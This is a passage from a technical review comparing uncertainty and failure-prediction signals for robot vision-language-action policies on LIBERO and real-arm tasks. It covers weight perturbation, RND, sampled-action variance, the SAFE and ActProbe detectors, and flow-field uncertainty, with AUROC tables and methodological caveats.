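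The idea is that training firmly establishes the right action in familiar situations, so small changes to the weights should have little effect there. However, the size of the noise does not depend on how much data the policy has seen, so as with dropout, the spread of its outputs need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, if a model predicts w × x and the noise added to w has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the prediction at x = 1 is 0.01 whether the model learned w from ten examples or a million.

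Lee and Har measured how well uncertainty signals predicted failure in 6,000 runs across 12 altered sets of LIBERO tasks. The alterations changed the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. They also tested a real robot arm, trained to put a green cup in a box, on the same task with a black cup. The two density-type signals, random network distillation (RND) and the distance to the nearest of several cluster centres, both use the policy's features from successful runs.

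| Signal | Type | Average AUROC, 12 simulated sets | AUROC, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | Disagreement | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Entropy of sampled positions | Action-based | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled actions | Action-based | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| RND | Density-type | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Distance to cluster centres | Density-type | 0.625 | 0.822 |

Weight perturbation had the highest average in simulation, but its lead over action entropy was narrow. Each method had the best score on five of the 12 sets. The gap in their averages comes mostly from one set, in which objects had moved and entropy scored 0.428. Without that set, the averages are 0.886 and 0.880.

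Lee and Har describe their method as training-free, but they used failed runs to choose the strength of the noise. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where a strength of 0.3 gave an AUROC of only 0.40. Engineers would therefore need some failed runs from their own robot to set the noise strength. Each altered copy of the network requires one extra pass. A single copy did nearly as well as four, with an average AUROC of 0.852 in simulation.

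The absolute results may also be too favourable. Each run's score is the highest value it reached, and failed runs tend to last longer because they continue until time runs out. If failed runs lasted 35 steps and successful ones 20, a useless detector that produced independent random scores at each step would give the failed run the higher maximum 64% of the time (35/55), for an AUROC of 0.64. This affects every signal in the comparison, so it does not explain which one did best.

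### Three kinds of signal on the same tasks

Keller's and Lee's teams both tested density-type, disagreement and action-based signals on the same tasks, and their rankings differ. The table gives AUROCs for predicting failure:

| Test | Density-type | Disagreement | Action-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, within LIBERO-10 tasks | 0.57 and 0.61 | 0.54 and 0.55 | Near or below 0.5 |
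| Lee and Har, 12 altered sets | 0.63 and 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.81 and 0.84 |
| Lee and Har, real arm | 0.82 and 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.72 and 0.80 |

The timing of the measurement probably explains some of the difference. Keller and colleagues scored only the first observation, before the robot had moved, whereas Lee and Har scored the whole run, including the period when a failing robot may hesitate or repeat its actions.

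The mix of tasks also affects the results, because each of Lee and Har's simulated sets combines runs from ten tasks. A density-type signal may be high throughout an unusual but easy task, which lowers its AUROC over the whole set. The real arm had only one task, and Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity was more closely related to failure there. The real-arm test had only 20 failed runs, so its ranking of the signals is uncertain.

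Zhang's comparison had no action-based signals. It included disagreement about values, which neither VLA study measured, and this also predicted harm better than density did.

### Detectors trained on failed runs

If engineers can collect failed runs, they can train a detector to recognize them directly. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network that takes the features from a VLA's last layer at each step and outputs a failure score. The network learns from runs labeled only as successes or failures, with no label for when a run went wrong.

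The researchers tested the detector on tasks that it had not trained on. The policies themselves were not necessarily unfamiliar with these tasks, since those in the LIBERO tests had trained on LIBERO. The test therefore measures whether signs of failure transfer between tasks, not whether the detector works when the policy meets something new. The AUROCs for predicting failure were:

| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
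|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy of the action probabilities | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RND | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Distance between features | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| *SAFE*, simple network | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

π0 has no explicit action probabilities. Entropy did poorly, as it did in the tests by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues. The trained detector had a clear advantage on SimplerEnv, another simulator, but a simple distance measure or the variance of sampled actions sometimes did better on LIBERO.

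The density-type signals in this table also had the advantage of using data from failed runs, whereas an ordinary density estimate would use only normal data. The distance score, for example, is the distance to features from successful runs minus the distance to features from failed ones.

*SAFE* uses features the policy has already computed, so it adds less than a millisecond per decision. Generating ten action samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST about 2.2 times slower.

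Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, tested how well such detectors work early in a run, using only its first quarter. The simple version of *SAFE* had an average AUROC, over four combinations of policy and simulator, of 0.765 on tasks in its training data and 0.648 on new tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a policy's features mix the appearance of the scene with signs of failure, so the detector partly learns what the training tasks look like.

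ActProbe, the paper's own detector, computes two signals from the policy's actions alone. They are the overall size of the action chunk and how much the plan has changed since the last chunk. If the last chunk set a joint's movement at a future step to 0.2 and the new one sets it to 0.5, that step contributes (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 to the second signal. A small network combines both signals with the time and a description of the task. ActProbe's average AUROC on new tasks was 0.738. It needs labelled failures for training and adds about 3 ms per decision.

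A detector that used only the disagreement between successive chunks of planned actions, with no training on failures, did better than *SAFE*'s simple network on new tasks in two of the three settings where both applied.

### Uncertainty in the flow that generates an action

Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, estimate uncertainty from a single action chunk while the policy is generating it. If nearby paths through the flow are converging, the final action is nearly settled. If they are not, several actions are still possible. For an action with one number, the variance of the final action is

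(1 − τ)²/τ × [1 + (1 − τ)v′]

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action), and v′ is the rate at which the velocity changes with the current value. Halfway through, at τ = 0.5, the variance is 0 if v′ = −2, which means that all nearby paths lead to the same action. It is 0.5 if v′ = 0. The formula is exact for a perfect flow, but for a trained network it is an estimate. It describes how much one policy's actions can vary, not how much its weights could vary given the data, so it does not directly measure epistemic uncertainty.

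The researchers tested the signal on a policy called π0.5 in LIBERO tasks that involve different objects. They moved objects progressively further from their usual positions. Average uncertainty rose at every stage, while the policy's success rate fell:

| Displacement | None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.6% | 89.8% | 54.7% | 34.0% | 10.2% |

The increase was clearest at τ = 0.5, the earliest stage they examined, when the chunk depends more on the camera images and less on what earlier flow steps have determined.

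This shows that the average signal increases with the size of one kind of shift. Ben-Ami and colleagues do not report an AUROC for detecting the shift or predicting failure, so it is unclear how well an alarm based on the signal would work. Success falls as the objects move further, so any signal that increases with displacement would also correlate with failure, even if it could not be used to predict which runs at a given displacement would fail.

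Lee and Har's results suggest caution about flow uncertainty. They also tested π0.5 on the object tasks with moved objects, where it succeeded in 21% of runs. The variance of sampled actions predicted failure there with an AUROC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance. Flow uncertainty is a different signal, but it is closely related to the spread of sampled actions. At τ = 0.9, Ben-Ami and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between flow uncertainty and the action entropy of whole chunks. The patterns of the two signals across the actions within a chunk had a correlation of 0.80.

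Action entropy and flow uncertainty differ mainly when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a robot is equally likely to reach for an object at position −1 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The variance over many samples is 1.01. Late in the flow, the action chunk is already heading for one of the two positions, so the remaining variance is at most 0.01. When a robot had to put two pots on a stove in either order, action entropy was much higher than in other tasks, but flow uncertainty was only slightly higher.

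Ben-Ami and colleagues use the signal to decide how many actions to carry out before the policy plans again. In the task with two pots, the policy succeeded in 75% of runs with either flow uncertainty or entropy, but needed 15% fewer decisions with flow uncertainty. Across the four displacements, the success rate was 49.2% with flow uncertainty, 48.7% with entropy and 47.2% with a fixed plan of ten actions. The policy planned more often with both adaptive methods than with the fixed one, which could account for part of the small improvement.

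Neither method needs examples of failure. Generating a chunk took 68 ms without an uncertainty estimate, 204 ms with flow uncertainty and 583 ms with entropy based on 20 samples.
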